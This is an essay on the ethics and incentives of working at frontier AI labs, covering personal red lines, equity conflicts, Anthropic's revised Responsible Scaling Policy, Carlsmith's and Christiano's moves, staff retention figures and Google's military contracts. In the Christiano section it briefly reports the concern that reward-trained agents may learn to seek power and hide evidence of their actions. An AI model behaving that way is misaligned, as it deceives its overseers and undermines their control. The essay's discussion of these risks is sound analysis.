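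It would be very hard to pay someone to cross a red line that worked like this, but Tetlock found a weakness. People often accept a forbidden trade once somebody redescribes it as a choice between two things they hold sacred, such as lives against lives. The race argument does this. A manager who asked Owen to ignore a danger for the sake of revenue would probably fail, but Owen might listen if the manager said that stopping would hand the future to a more reckless company. The manager may be right, so Owen should decide beforehand whether his line has an exception for that case.

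Only a minority of people see AI itself in moral terms, according to research that the psychologist Michael Inzlicht describes in his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* Oldemburgo de Mello grants that an absolute objection to AI could be reasonable, but asks whether it is, given what we know about AI and about how people come to moralise things. A consequentialist's red line differs from an absolute objection because the person who holds it should be able to say what evidence would make her drop it. She should specify that evidence before she is under pressure, because otherwise she will tend to find it when she wants to drop the line.

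### Do employees' views drift?

In April 2025 the activist Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, told laboratory staff to quit in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*. She accepted that joining had made some sense when the companies were small enough for a few worried people to shape their culture, and in 2016 she had thought that safety people should go to OpenAI. But she called it crazy to expect one recruit to influence a company with 1,000 employees, duties to investors and rivals to beat, and wrote that "the influence goes entirely the other way". She said anyone who still believed in changing a company from within had been "frogboiled", a reference to the story of the frog that doesn't notice the water getting hotter.

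Elmore thought the worst result was that people stay silent about the danger. In the comments on her post, she said they do so because they have signed confidentiality agreements, hope for a job at a laboratory, or defer to friends who work at one.

One critic replied that the corruption Elmore described didn't match what he had seen, and that working at a laboratory can give people the expertise and standing to be heard. She offered no measurements. If a laboratory's staff worry less than outsiders, that might be because calmer people apply, because worried people resign, or because employees have seen good reasons to be reassured. Researchers could separate these explanations by recording people's views before they join and asking again every year, including after they leave.

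Another commenter was unsure about her claim that nobody should work at a laboratory, but he thought people tend to overestimate their influence on others and underestimate others' influence on them. For people who join anyway, he suggested living well below their salary and keeping friends outside the company, which is similar to 80,000 Hours' advice. He added that they could publish "yellow lines", at which they would seriously consider leaving, and red lines, at which they had decided in advance to leave.

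A useful line describes something that either happens or doesn't. "I'll leave if the company becomes reckless" is nearly worthless, because Owen will decide what counts as reckless, and he will like his colleagues by then. "I'll leave if the company releases a model after its own safety team has formally objected" is much better. His yellow line might be a safety report that comes out later than the model it covers, and crossing it might commit him to spending an evening discussing whether to leave with two friends who own no AI shares. Publishing the lines would help hold Owen to them, as the letter does at the clinic in Denver, because he would be embarrassed to ignore them.

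### Should safety staff own shares?

Spending less than one's salary does little to reduce the influence of shares that may be worth more than everything else an employee owns. In autumn 2025 a researcher who was about to join Anthropic to help shape Claude's character said online that he planned to accept equity. A critic objected that anyone whose work might show that a model is too dangerous to train or release should make sure they won't lose a fortune by saying so. The critic added that nobody can measure AI risk well, and that even honourable people rationalise when the evidence is ambiguous.

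An Anthropic employee said that his shares hardly affected his thinking. When he argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, he never noticed himself considering his shares. He thought friends, status and the pleasure of being on the inside distorted his views much more. He planned to give a lot of the money away.

The employee's introspection is weak evidence. Michael Steinman and colleagues, in *Of Principles and Pens* (2001), surveyed trainee doctors about free meals and gifts from drug companies. 61% said these promotions didn't influence their own prescribing, but only 16% thought other doctors were equally unaffected. The two beliefs can't both be accurate for the group as a whole. The employee may still be right that friendship matters more than money, but then staff need to guard against both.

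Donating the shares helps less than it seems to. Suppose an employee has $10 million in shares and promises a quarter of them to charity, and the company matches the gift share for share. The charity expects $5 million and the employee keeps $7.5 million. If a safety decision halves the share price, the charity loses $2.5 million and the employee loses $3.75 million. A generous person might mind the charity's loss more than their own.

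The recruit accepted that the conflict of interest was real. He wanted the money partly for donations and partly for ordinary reasons, such as his family and the freedom to choose later work, and said he would reconsider once he understood the job. He also worried that if safety staff had to refuse equity and got nothing in its place, researchers who care about both safety and money would have a reason to work on making models more powerful instead. Another participant pointed out that an employee with shares can tell colleagues that a delay will hurt him too, which may persuade them, though outsiders are more likely to trust someone with nothing at stake.

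The proposal that best withstands these objections is to give the people who judge safety cash instead of shares, at the same total value. This would remove a large conflict of interest, though loyalty to their friends and fear of losing their salaries could still influence them. It wouldn't make the jobs less attractive, because few of the recruit's reasons for wanting the money depend on getting it in shares.

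### When no single step crosses the line

In "The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer" (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man wearing a device that gives him a constant electric current. Its dial has 1,000 notches, and each week he may turn it up by one and receive $10,000. He can't feel the difference between one notch and the next, so he always has a reason to turn it. He ends up in agony and would gladly give back the $10 million to be free of the pain, but he can never turn the dial down.

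Quinn's case can also be an argument for red lines, though people often say they fail against dangers that grow gradually, since no single model is much riskier than the last. If the man judges each notch on its merits, he will go too far, so he should pick a stopping point at the start. He should keep to it even though the choice of notch 150 over notch 151 is arbitrary and someone can always point that out.

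Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied more capable models to stronger safeguards, included a defence against reaching dangerous abilities in small steps. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) promised to test a model for these abilities each time its effective compute, roughly the amount of computing behind its abilities, had grown fourfold. It aimed to set the warning threshold so that a model reaching it would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A model just below the threshold at one test would have grown at most fourfold by the next, leaving a margin before the sixfold increase.

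The arithmetic behind the red line was sound, but the tests for applying it weren't good enough. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the company's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing these tests didn't show that it was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic added the stricter safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, so the line had some effect even though nobody could say when the company had crossed it.

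### The promise to pause

The 2023 policy also committed Anthropic to pause training or delay releases whenever it couldn't meet the safety requirements for its next level of models, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to. If other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, the policy said, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen these commitments substantially in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe, but only after consulting governments. The board could amend the policy after consulting the trust that chooses most board members.

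The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records several amendments. In October 2024 the company dropped the sixfold margin and moved its regular tests from every three months to every six, because frequent testing was crowding out better testing. In March 2025 it gave up a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter security standard, it decided that the standard no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave a reason for each change and also added new danger thresholds. It still called its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

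Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed that commitment.

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Pause training or delay release | Describe the gap in a public risk report, and delay only in certain situations |
| If rivals take bigger risks | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | A reason not to promise to stop alone |
| Safeguards for future models | Requirements | Public goals for Anthropic, and recommendations for the whole industry |

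Under the new policy, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic can't yet do the same. The promise doesn't cover the situation people worry about most, in which Anthropic is level with a rival with poor safeguards.

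Anthropic's main reason was a version of the race argument. It said that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that politics had turned against regulation and that no single company could provide some of the safeguards it would need. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

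Openly revising a safety commitment is more honest than quietly lowering the standard, but many people who had relied on Anthropic's promise were angry. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any laboratory's safety commitments worthless. That last conclusion goes too far, because Anthropic held to its limits on military use that year even though doing so harmed it considerably.

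### Karnofsky's defence

The fullest defence came from Holden Karnofsky, who helped invent such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic to work on its own. He is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president, and so has a large financial stake in it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that a voluntary pause by one company had never been a core goal. He had hoped that the policies would push companies to improve their safeguards and give governments something to turn into law. He wished the original hadn't sounded so much like a promise to stop alone.

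One critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, as Ulysses had his sailors bind him so he could hear the Sirens safely. He argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Another said people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky answered that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what, and that his own writing had always discussed escape clauses.

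The documents mostly support the critics. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic called the policy a set of protocols it was "unilaterally adopting" and singled out the commitment to pause. Readers knew the policy would change but had little reason to expect that particular change. An employee who joined because of a company's promise should therefore have a personal red line that settles what to do if the company withdraws it.

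Karnofsky's stronger argument is that the old rule was distorting the company's judgement. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without something like a pause, perhaps for years, which he didn't think would be a good idea. Under the old rule, staff would constantly have had to argue either that a model was below the threshold or that the safeguards were good enough. A red line can therefore move motivated reasoning from the decision to the measurement. Karnofsky thought people would find it easier to report a risk honestly if the report didn't automatically stop the company.

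That is a good reason to have someone else do the measuring. Version 3.0 provides for outside experts to review its risk reports, but requires this only once models reach a very high level of capability.

### What would stopping achieve?

Karnofsky allows that a company should sometimes stop. He has said he would personally want no further part in a project if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the AI might be able to take over and might want to, but nobody could tell, he would ask what a pause would accomplish. It might convince governments and rivals that the danger was real, or they might laugh and carry on. He doubts that anyone can write down the right conditions for stopping in advance, because they depend on politics and on what evidence the company could show.

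In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, he rejected the idea that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side races although all would rather slow down together. He thinks too many of the companies don't want to slow down at all, and that if Anthropic dropped out, they would celebrate and recruit more easily. Even if everyone who shared his worries left the industry, he expects progress would slow only slightly and the world would be worse off overall.

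If he is right about the rivals, a promise to stop alone wins little cooperation. But his approach leaves the decision to people with billions of dollars at stake, who must decide quickly on ambiguous evidence. A rule is most likely to beat judgement under those conditions. A critic of the new policy also pointed out that caution isn't a permanent quality of a company. If a careful developer always keeps up with a careless one, it is hard to say what makes it careful. The promise is the greater danger if stopping alone would almost never do good, because the company would mostly stop for no benefit. If stopping alone would often do good, the greater danger is that a company trusting its own judgement will find reasons not to stop.

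Anthropic has since shown that it can slow down without a rule that forces it to. In June 2026 it called for developers to have a way to pause if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage, but warned that slowing down alone could backfire (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, 2026). On 30 November it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). It also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Dario Amodei said that no incident had forced the decision. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe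 that AI could not be built safely.

Karnofsky had predicted that a company pausing alone to raise the alarm would look deluded and help its rivals raise money. But Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. Investors may have liked a short delay with a set date. They might react very differently to a pause of several years, which Karnofsky feared the old policy would require.

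## What persuades people to join?

Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 believing that the technology it builds has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, studying how soon powerful AI might arrive and how badly it might go. He went to Anthropic to help design Claude's "constitution", the document that sets out how the model should behave, and explained his reasons in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

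Carlsmith concedes most of what a critic of Anthropic might say. He thinks the company has a serious chance of playing an important part in human extinction, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive. He also thinks nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He spent much of a year writing up the most promising plan he knows, which is either to get lucky or to have weaker AIs solve the problem quickly.

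### From the danger to the job

He doesn't make Ruth's argument about cures. He thinks the medical and economic benefits don't currently justify the risk, and that even a purely selfish person would probably do better if superintelligence came a few years later. He thinks only the race argument could justify building it, and he warns against using that argument as cover for "I want to be part of the action".

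He would like governments and companies to agree that nobody may build superintelligence until people understand far better how to make it safe. Until they agree, he doesn't think Anthropic should shut down alone, because some of its rivals intend to continue regardless.

Carlsmith's claim that no company should be able to impose the risk is about what a sensible world would allow, and it doesn't settle what a person should do in a world where companies can. Someone can believe that nobody should own a private nuclear arsenal and still take a job guarding one, if the arsenal will exist either way and a good guard makes an accident less likely. The comparison is slightly too favorable to Carlsmith, because a guard doesn't improve the bombs, whereas giving Claude a better character also makes it a better product.

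Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A company at the frontier can study the most capable models, publish what goes wrong with them and press for good regulation. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he weakens this comparison in his footnotes, where he points out that many of Anthropic's staff might otherwise be doing useful safety work at nonprofits or in government. He is also wary of any story in which Anthropic does the right thing at a crippling cost to its business. Yet he thinks Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race. He hadn't specified what conditions would call for that, and a reader asked him what they were.

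### May he take part?

Carlsmith says that joining Anthropic could be right even if the company did more harm than good overall. He reasons that, by default, an employee strengthens whatever the employer is doing, so working for a harmful company does harm. But he thinks one person's work can do good even at such a company.

That deals only with the consequences. In a footnote, he raises moral constraints and the idea that you should follow whatever policy you would want everyone who reasons like you to follow, but he doesn't work through either. Instead he reports a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows are right to work on safety at AI companies, and he mentions Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez at Anthropic.

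Intuitions about cases are legitimate evidence in ethics, and the surgeon example works only because nearly everyone recoils at it. But the surgeon is a stranger, while Carlsmith was judging people he knows for a choice he was about to make himself. His intuition still counts against a rule that nobody may work for a harmful organisation, and he claims little more for it than that. It doesn't answer Owen's objection that the people in danger never agreed to the risk.

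Perhaps the best answer Carlsmith could give is that someone whose work lowers the danger isn't helping to impose it. In that case, whether he may take the job depends on whether his work actually lowers the danger.

Carlsmith discusses the objection that a constitution is useful only if the model follows it, and that most of the danger may come from models that don't. On this view, it is easy to tell a model not to take over the world but hard to get it to obey. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this objection, but he also expects some danger from models that follow badly chosen instructions to the letter, as in the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he had asked for. He thinks the constitution could matter in ways nobody has foreseen, and that he is especially well placed to work on it. He calls the project a challenge "unprecedented in the history of our species".

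He also negotiated before he joined. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about anything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. If he can't do the public writing he wants to, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

### What his readers said

One reader wrote that Carlsmith's essay was a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and that he was straining to rationalize taking the job. Another replied that Carlsmith simply weighed the objections differently. That seems fair, since honestly listing the objections to his own plan shouldn't count against his case for it.

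The critic's better point was that Carlsmith could work against the companies, for example as a lobbyist or diplomat for a treaty on superintelligence. Carlsmith discusses restraint in general terms, saying that the world also needs safety research and that insiders can help promote restraint by sharing evidence of danger. But he doesn't explain why he personally would do more good at Anthropic than elsewhere. He says that much of his uncertainty is about this question and that it is the most likely reason he would leave, but he declines to go into the details, so readers can't check his reasoning.

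Others asked about politics. One thought that many Anthropic employees shared Carlsmith's beliefs and wondered why the company's lobbying didn't reflect them. Another asked why Carlsmith hadn't signed a public statement calling for superintelligence to be banned until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. He replied that he hadn't worked out what kind of public support to require, and that he might still sign.

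### Karnofsky and the hens

Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of Open Philanthropy, had joined Anthropic earlier in 2025. He told Wiblin that he rated humanity's handling of AI close to 0 out of 10, though he still gave roughly even odds that things would go well. He accepts that joining a race would be wrong if it were like littering, where the world would be better if everyone who thinks as you do held back, but he doesn't believe that most people in this race think as he does.

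Karnofsky's hopes for Anthropic draw on his experience with campaigns for cage-free eggs. Many animal campaigners had been trying to persuade people to become vegan, but those funded by Open Philanthropy asked grocers and fast-food chains to promise to buy only cage-free eggs. The companies gave in quickly, because the change was cheap and the protests were embarrassing. Karnofsky put compliance at about half, maybe more, and called the programme the most successful Open Philanthropy had run. He wants Anthropic to develop safety measures that are cheap enough for its rivals to copy, and he says the goal is to make the situation better, not good.

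Half is a good result for hens, because every farm that stops using cages helps its own hens. It's less reassuring for AI, where a single company that ignored the safety measures might cause a disaster for everyone. Karnofsky answers that careful companies with most of the world's resources could use their own AIs to detect and counter rogue ones. That might work, but only if the careful companies stay ahead.

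Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president gives him a stake in the company wherever he works, and he treats this as a reason to join. A nonprofit's great advantage is its neutrality, but nobody would have believed Karnofsky was neutral, so he gave up less by joining Anthropic than most people would. This reasoning makes sense as far as his reputation goes, but it doesn't make his opinion of Anthropic more reliable, and he says he isn't neutral. It also applies to very few other people, and he doesn't think everyone who wants to work on AI safety should join Anthropic.

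### Christiano joins the board

On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The day before, an Anthropic researcher whose fears were much the same as Christiano's had resigned, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), to draw attention to what he saw as irresponsible AI development.

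Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, puts the risk of an irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, implying that he expects the annual risk to rise to an average of about 6% in the second and third years. He thinks AI may soon automate AI research. Within six months of full automation, AI could make more progress in algorithms than researchers have made in the nearly ten years since they invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Companies also train their agents to earn as much reward as possible, which could teach the agents to seek power and hide evidence of what they have done.

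He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, isn't on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that he was joining because OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He added that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. Carlsmith had also worried that people would take his move as a sign of approval, and wrote his essay partly to limit this. The many more people who don't read such disclaimers will see that someone famous for worrying about AI risk has joined the board and assume that he found something reassuring.

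Christiano is harder to accuse of complicity than Carlsmith. He sits on the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how OpenAI manages risk, and he doesn't help build or improve its models. The question is whether the committee makes OpenAI do anything it wouldn't otherwise have done. OpenAI shelved a launch the following month after a model failed its safety tests, but it is unclear whether Christiano made any difference.

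### What Meta's money could buy

Few recruits publish their motives at length, so for most of them the best evidence is which offers they accepted and which they turned down. Meta's recruiting in 2025 was something like an experiment.

Top software engineers could already earn more than $700,000 a year around 2023, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. In the summer of 2025, Mark Zuckerberg began recruiting for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, often contacting researchers himself. Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million and that none of his best people had accepted. Several well-known OpenAI researchers joined Meta within weeks. One of them, Lucas Beyer, denied that he and two colleagues had received such bonuses.

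Some people reportedly turned Meta down at first but later joined. Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher with his own start-up, reportedly refused about $125 million over four years. After he met Zuckerberg, Meta doubled the offer and he accepted. Andrew Tulloch, a cofounder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly refused a package that could have reached $1.5 billion over six years, a description that Meta disputed. He joined Meta that October. If either man had a moral objection to Meta, it didn't stop him from joining in the end, but he may have refused at first simply because he liked his own company or was bargaining.

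Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers to Anthropic's staff. OODA Loop reported him saying that matching them would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached, and that his employees were staying regardless. Their staying doesn't show that they cared more about the mission than about money, because they could have hoped, though not known, that their shares would become worth more than Meta's offers. Anthropic's last announced valuation before that summer was $61.5 billion, and it went public in November 2026 at $1.5 trillion, about 24 times as much. An employee who held $5 million in shares and turned down $100 million from Meta would have ended up with about $120 million, less any dilution from later share issues.

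Several of Meta's recruits left quickly, some of them for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). OpenAI tried to keep its own employees by letting new employees' stock options vest sooner and by paying retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million.

### Who stays and who moves

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers, reported that Anthropic kept a larger share of its recruits than its rivals did. According to Dataconomy, it counted people as retained if they were still there at the end of their second year. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports more recent figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to follow 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies.

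| Company | Still there after two years (2025 report) | Average yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 | Hires for each departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 152% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 27% | 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 97% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | not reported | 3 (2025) |

Anthropic loses researchers and engineers at roughly a quarter of Google DeepMind's rate. The last column shows an elevenfold difference between the two, but much of that gap comes from growth. Suppose each laboratory starts a year with 100 researchers and engineers. Anthropic grows by 152, with a net gain of 21 people for each departure, so about 7 leave. OpenAI grows by 97, with a net gain of 4.7 for each departure, so about 21 leave. Google DeepMind grows by 27, with a net gain of one for each departure, so 27 leave. These estimates are rough because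 the growth rates are averages over several years and the ratios cover different periods.

Anthropic's staff have also had little time to become disillusioned. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated in November 2026 that the median employee had been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*. His estimate fits Zeki's figures, since a workforce that grows by 152% a year doubles in nine months. Start-ups commonly make new employees wait a year before any shares vest, which gives many people who want to leave a reason to put it off.

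The 80% figure avoids this problem because it covers people who had joined at least two years earlier. But anyone who left Anthropic in those years gave up shares that were about to rise sharply in value. Investors valued the company at about $4 billion in the spring of 2023 and at $61.5 billion in March 2025. By June 2026 its valuation was $965 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. The 80% figure therefore doesn't show whether employees stayed because they believed in the mission or because they expected the share price to rise.

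OpenAI's value also rose steeply before SignalFire's report, yet a third of its recruits left within two years. Google DeepMind kept almost as many as Anthropic, although shares in its parent company, Alphabet, rose far less. So the prospect of sudden wealth can't fully explain why people stay. Devotion to safety can't either, since Google DeepMind was never known mainly for that. Contracts may also have affected retention. Fortune (2025) reports that rival companies used strict noncompete agreements to keep their researchers, and English courts are more willing than Californian ones to enforce them.

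SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and that the ratio for Google DeepMind was almost eleven to one. Anthropic was probably more attractive, though a small company that is hiring fast tends to gain more people from its rivals than it loses to them anyway.

Among people who had left Google DeepMind in the year before Zeki's report, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If worry about AI risk had driven most of these moves, Meta would surely have drawn a smaller share. Current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons, including cash from Meta and Microsoft, shares in companies about to go public, low morale and frustration at Google's position in the AI race. One former engineer said people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory and suddenly had to build products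 for Google.

Ambitious people like to work at a leading laboratory, and those who want to influence how the most powerful AI turns out also have a reason to work at one. Two famous departures from Google DeepMind in June 2026 are consistent with this. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, who helped lead work on Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) notes that the laboratory's models no longer held the top places on leaderboards and that it released new ones more slowly than its rivals.

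### How companies describe the work

The laboratories offer recruits a purpose as well as money. The OpenAI Foundation says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's job advertisements have described AI research as big science, in which the whole company works on a few very large projects instead of many small puzzles. Zuckerberg, recruiting for Meta, said researchers used to ask how many people they would manage, but now wanted to manage as few as possible and to have the most computer chips.

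A sense that time is short may also persuade people to join. Christiano notes that OpenAI has predicted AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Conscientious researchers may see this as their last chance to help, and ambitious ones as their last chance to do important work. Axios describes a more selfish motive, in which researchers worry that AI will soon do their jobs and want to earn as much as they can first.

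A grand mission doesn't separate idealistic recruits from ambitious ones very well, and many people are both. A recruiter told Axios that the motives were partly money and partly "some ego about changing the world". Another source told Axios that Amodei has worried that new recruits were coming to Anthropic for the money and not the mission. An interviewer would struggle to tell the difference, because every applicant knows what the mission is.

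### Students with scruples

People just starting to look for work have less reason to defend an employer. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Most of its results come from the 90 who were in their final year or had just graduated. When this group ranked six considerations in a job, pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31. Ethical concerns came last, at 5.01, behind professional development, work-life balance, location and workplace culture.

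A low rank doesn't prove that someone has no red lines. A student who would never work for an arms manufacturer may rule out those jobs first and then choose among the rest by salary. The survey partly tested this by asking about five possible concerns, such as military work and invasion of privacy, and comparing the answers with the companies each student had applied to. About 65% had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Among those who had applied to a company connected with something that concerned them, only 55% said examples of its conduct made them less likely to apply there.

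Many of the others used the replaceability argument. About a fifth of those who wouldn't change their minds said that prestige and salary outweighed their concerns. The Canadians more often wrote that they were desperate for any job, while the Americans more often mentioned pay and careers. One American said that applying depended on "how much they are willing to buy my morals from me".

The students also thought their field cared less than they did. While 30% were concerned about military use of their work, they guessed that only 17% of the field was. Invasion of privacy strongly concerned 22% of the students, but only 1% thought that was the typical view. Some of this may be self-flattery, as with the trainee doctors who thought drug companies influenced only their colleagues. But if the students do underestimate one another, a recruit with doubts may keep quiet even among people who share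 them.

The sample is small, the students volunteered, and none of the questions was about frontier AI laboratories. Applying for a job is also different from accepting one, and a graduate who fears having no income is in a very different position from a researcher with several $1 million offers.

### The price of a bad conscience

Economists have tried to measure how much extra pay people want to do work they think is wrong. For "What Price the Moral High Ground?" (1996), Robert Frank asked graduating Cornell University students to choose between pairs of jobs with the same pay and conditions. Nearly nine in ten would rather write advertisements for the American Cancer Society than for Camel cigarettes. On average, they wanted about $24,000 more a year to switch to Camel, a large sum for a new graduate at the time. But the jobs were hypothetical, so the students gave up no real money by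 turning one down.

In "Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work" (2020), Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber created a small laboratory labour market with real money and found that work involving an immoral act paid more because many people were reluctant to do it. Outside the laboratory, they found that industries people consider immoral also tend to pay higher wages. A good cause, by contrast, seems to attract workers. Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List advertised real data-entry jobs and found that about 25% more people applied when they described the employer's work as socially beneficial.

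AI laboratories pay so much mainly because few people can do the work and investors expect huge profits from it, not to compensate employees for guilt. Meta may have made enormous offers because researchers thought less of its mission, but it was also behind its rivals and couldn't offer shares in a start-up that might grow twentyfold.

Schneider and his colleagues also found that the people who minded immoral acts least were the most likely to end up doing the immoral work, because they would do it for less money. If AI companies recruit in the same way, refusals like Owen's will gradually leave them with staff who worry less about the danger. But this happens only if recruits see the work as wrong, and the laboratories tell them instead that it is among the most important good they could do. Carlsmith, for example, joined even though he worries a great deal about the danger. Researchers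 could find out which kind of person the laboratories attract more by measuring how much applicants mind causing harm before any offers go out, and then seeing who accepts.

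## Do red lines on weapons and surveillance decide where people work?

Students can object to military work in a survey without giving anything up. Employees of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic faced a harder decision in 2026, when the Pentagon wanted to use their companies' models for any lawful purpose. Hundreds protested, but only a handful publicly resigned over it.

### Google's shrinking promises

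When DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014, they obtained a promise that nobody would use its technology for military or intelligence purposes. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner quotes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, describing this term. The promise did not cover Google's other technology.

In 2017 Google began supplying AI to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for picking out people and vehicles in drone footage. In the spring of 2018 about 4,000 employees told Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, in a signed letter that the company should not be in the business of war. About a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract. The Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers.

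Pichai then published AI principles that listed things Google would not build, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles.

DeepMind went further on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human deciding each time. In July 2018 the company signed a public pledge not to take part in or support developing, making, trading or using them. Hassabis also signed, as did Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist.

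On 4 February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote a post announcing new principles for Google that dropped the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance. The post argued that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Under the new principles, Google considers whether a project's likely benefits substantially outweigh its harms, instead of ruling out these uses.

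Hassabis said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner thinks this can't be true, because the principles had just lost two prohibitions. Hassabis may have meant that the underlying values were the same, but an employee who had joined because of the list of prohibitions could no longer rely on it.

In April 2026 the press reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for classified work. The contract reportedly describes what the military "should not" do with them, wording that Turner considers non-binding. Google didn't announce the deal to its staff, and Turner heard about it in a group chat. Google still had some ethical limits, since it had stopped bidding for a military drone contract, apparently after an ethics review.

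### Turner's campaign

Turner was a research scientist at Google DeepMind. In January 2026, federal officers shot and killed Renée Good and Alex Pretti during an immigration crackdown in Minneapolis. Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to parts of the Department of Homeland Security, and set out to stop the sales. When the Pentagon began pressing AI companies for unrestricted use of their models, he took up that issue too.

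Turner didn't think Google would care if 100 ordinary engineers left, but he thought it might care a great deal about losing Dean, who helped lead the Gemini project, had publicly condemned Pretti's killing and had signed the 2018 pledge. He also preferred one very valuable person to a group because Google could break up a group by offering a few members $15 million each to stay. The others wouldn't know who was still prepared to leave, and might lose their nerve.

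| Whom Turner asked in 2026 | What he wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The heads of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud | An end to sales to the immigration agencies | None of them replied |
| Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist | A statement supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon | His office declined without giving a reason |
| Stuart Russell and his association for safe and ethical AI | A statement, after a poll of members | Russell agreed on stage, but there was no poll and no statement |
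| Jeff Dean | A signature on a legal brief supporting Anthropic | He signed |
| Google's lawyers | A brief from Google itself | Google didn't file one, though Microsoft did |
| Jeff Dean, with a petition from about 250 colleagues | Pressure on Pichai, and leadership of a new review body | He didn't take up the review body |
| Demis Hassabis | Consideration of a 25-page proposal for military contracts | He sent Turner to senior policy staff, who never gave an assessment |
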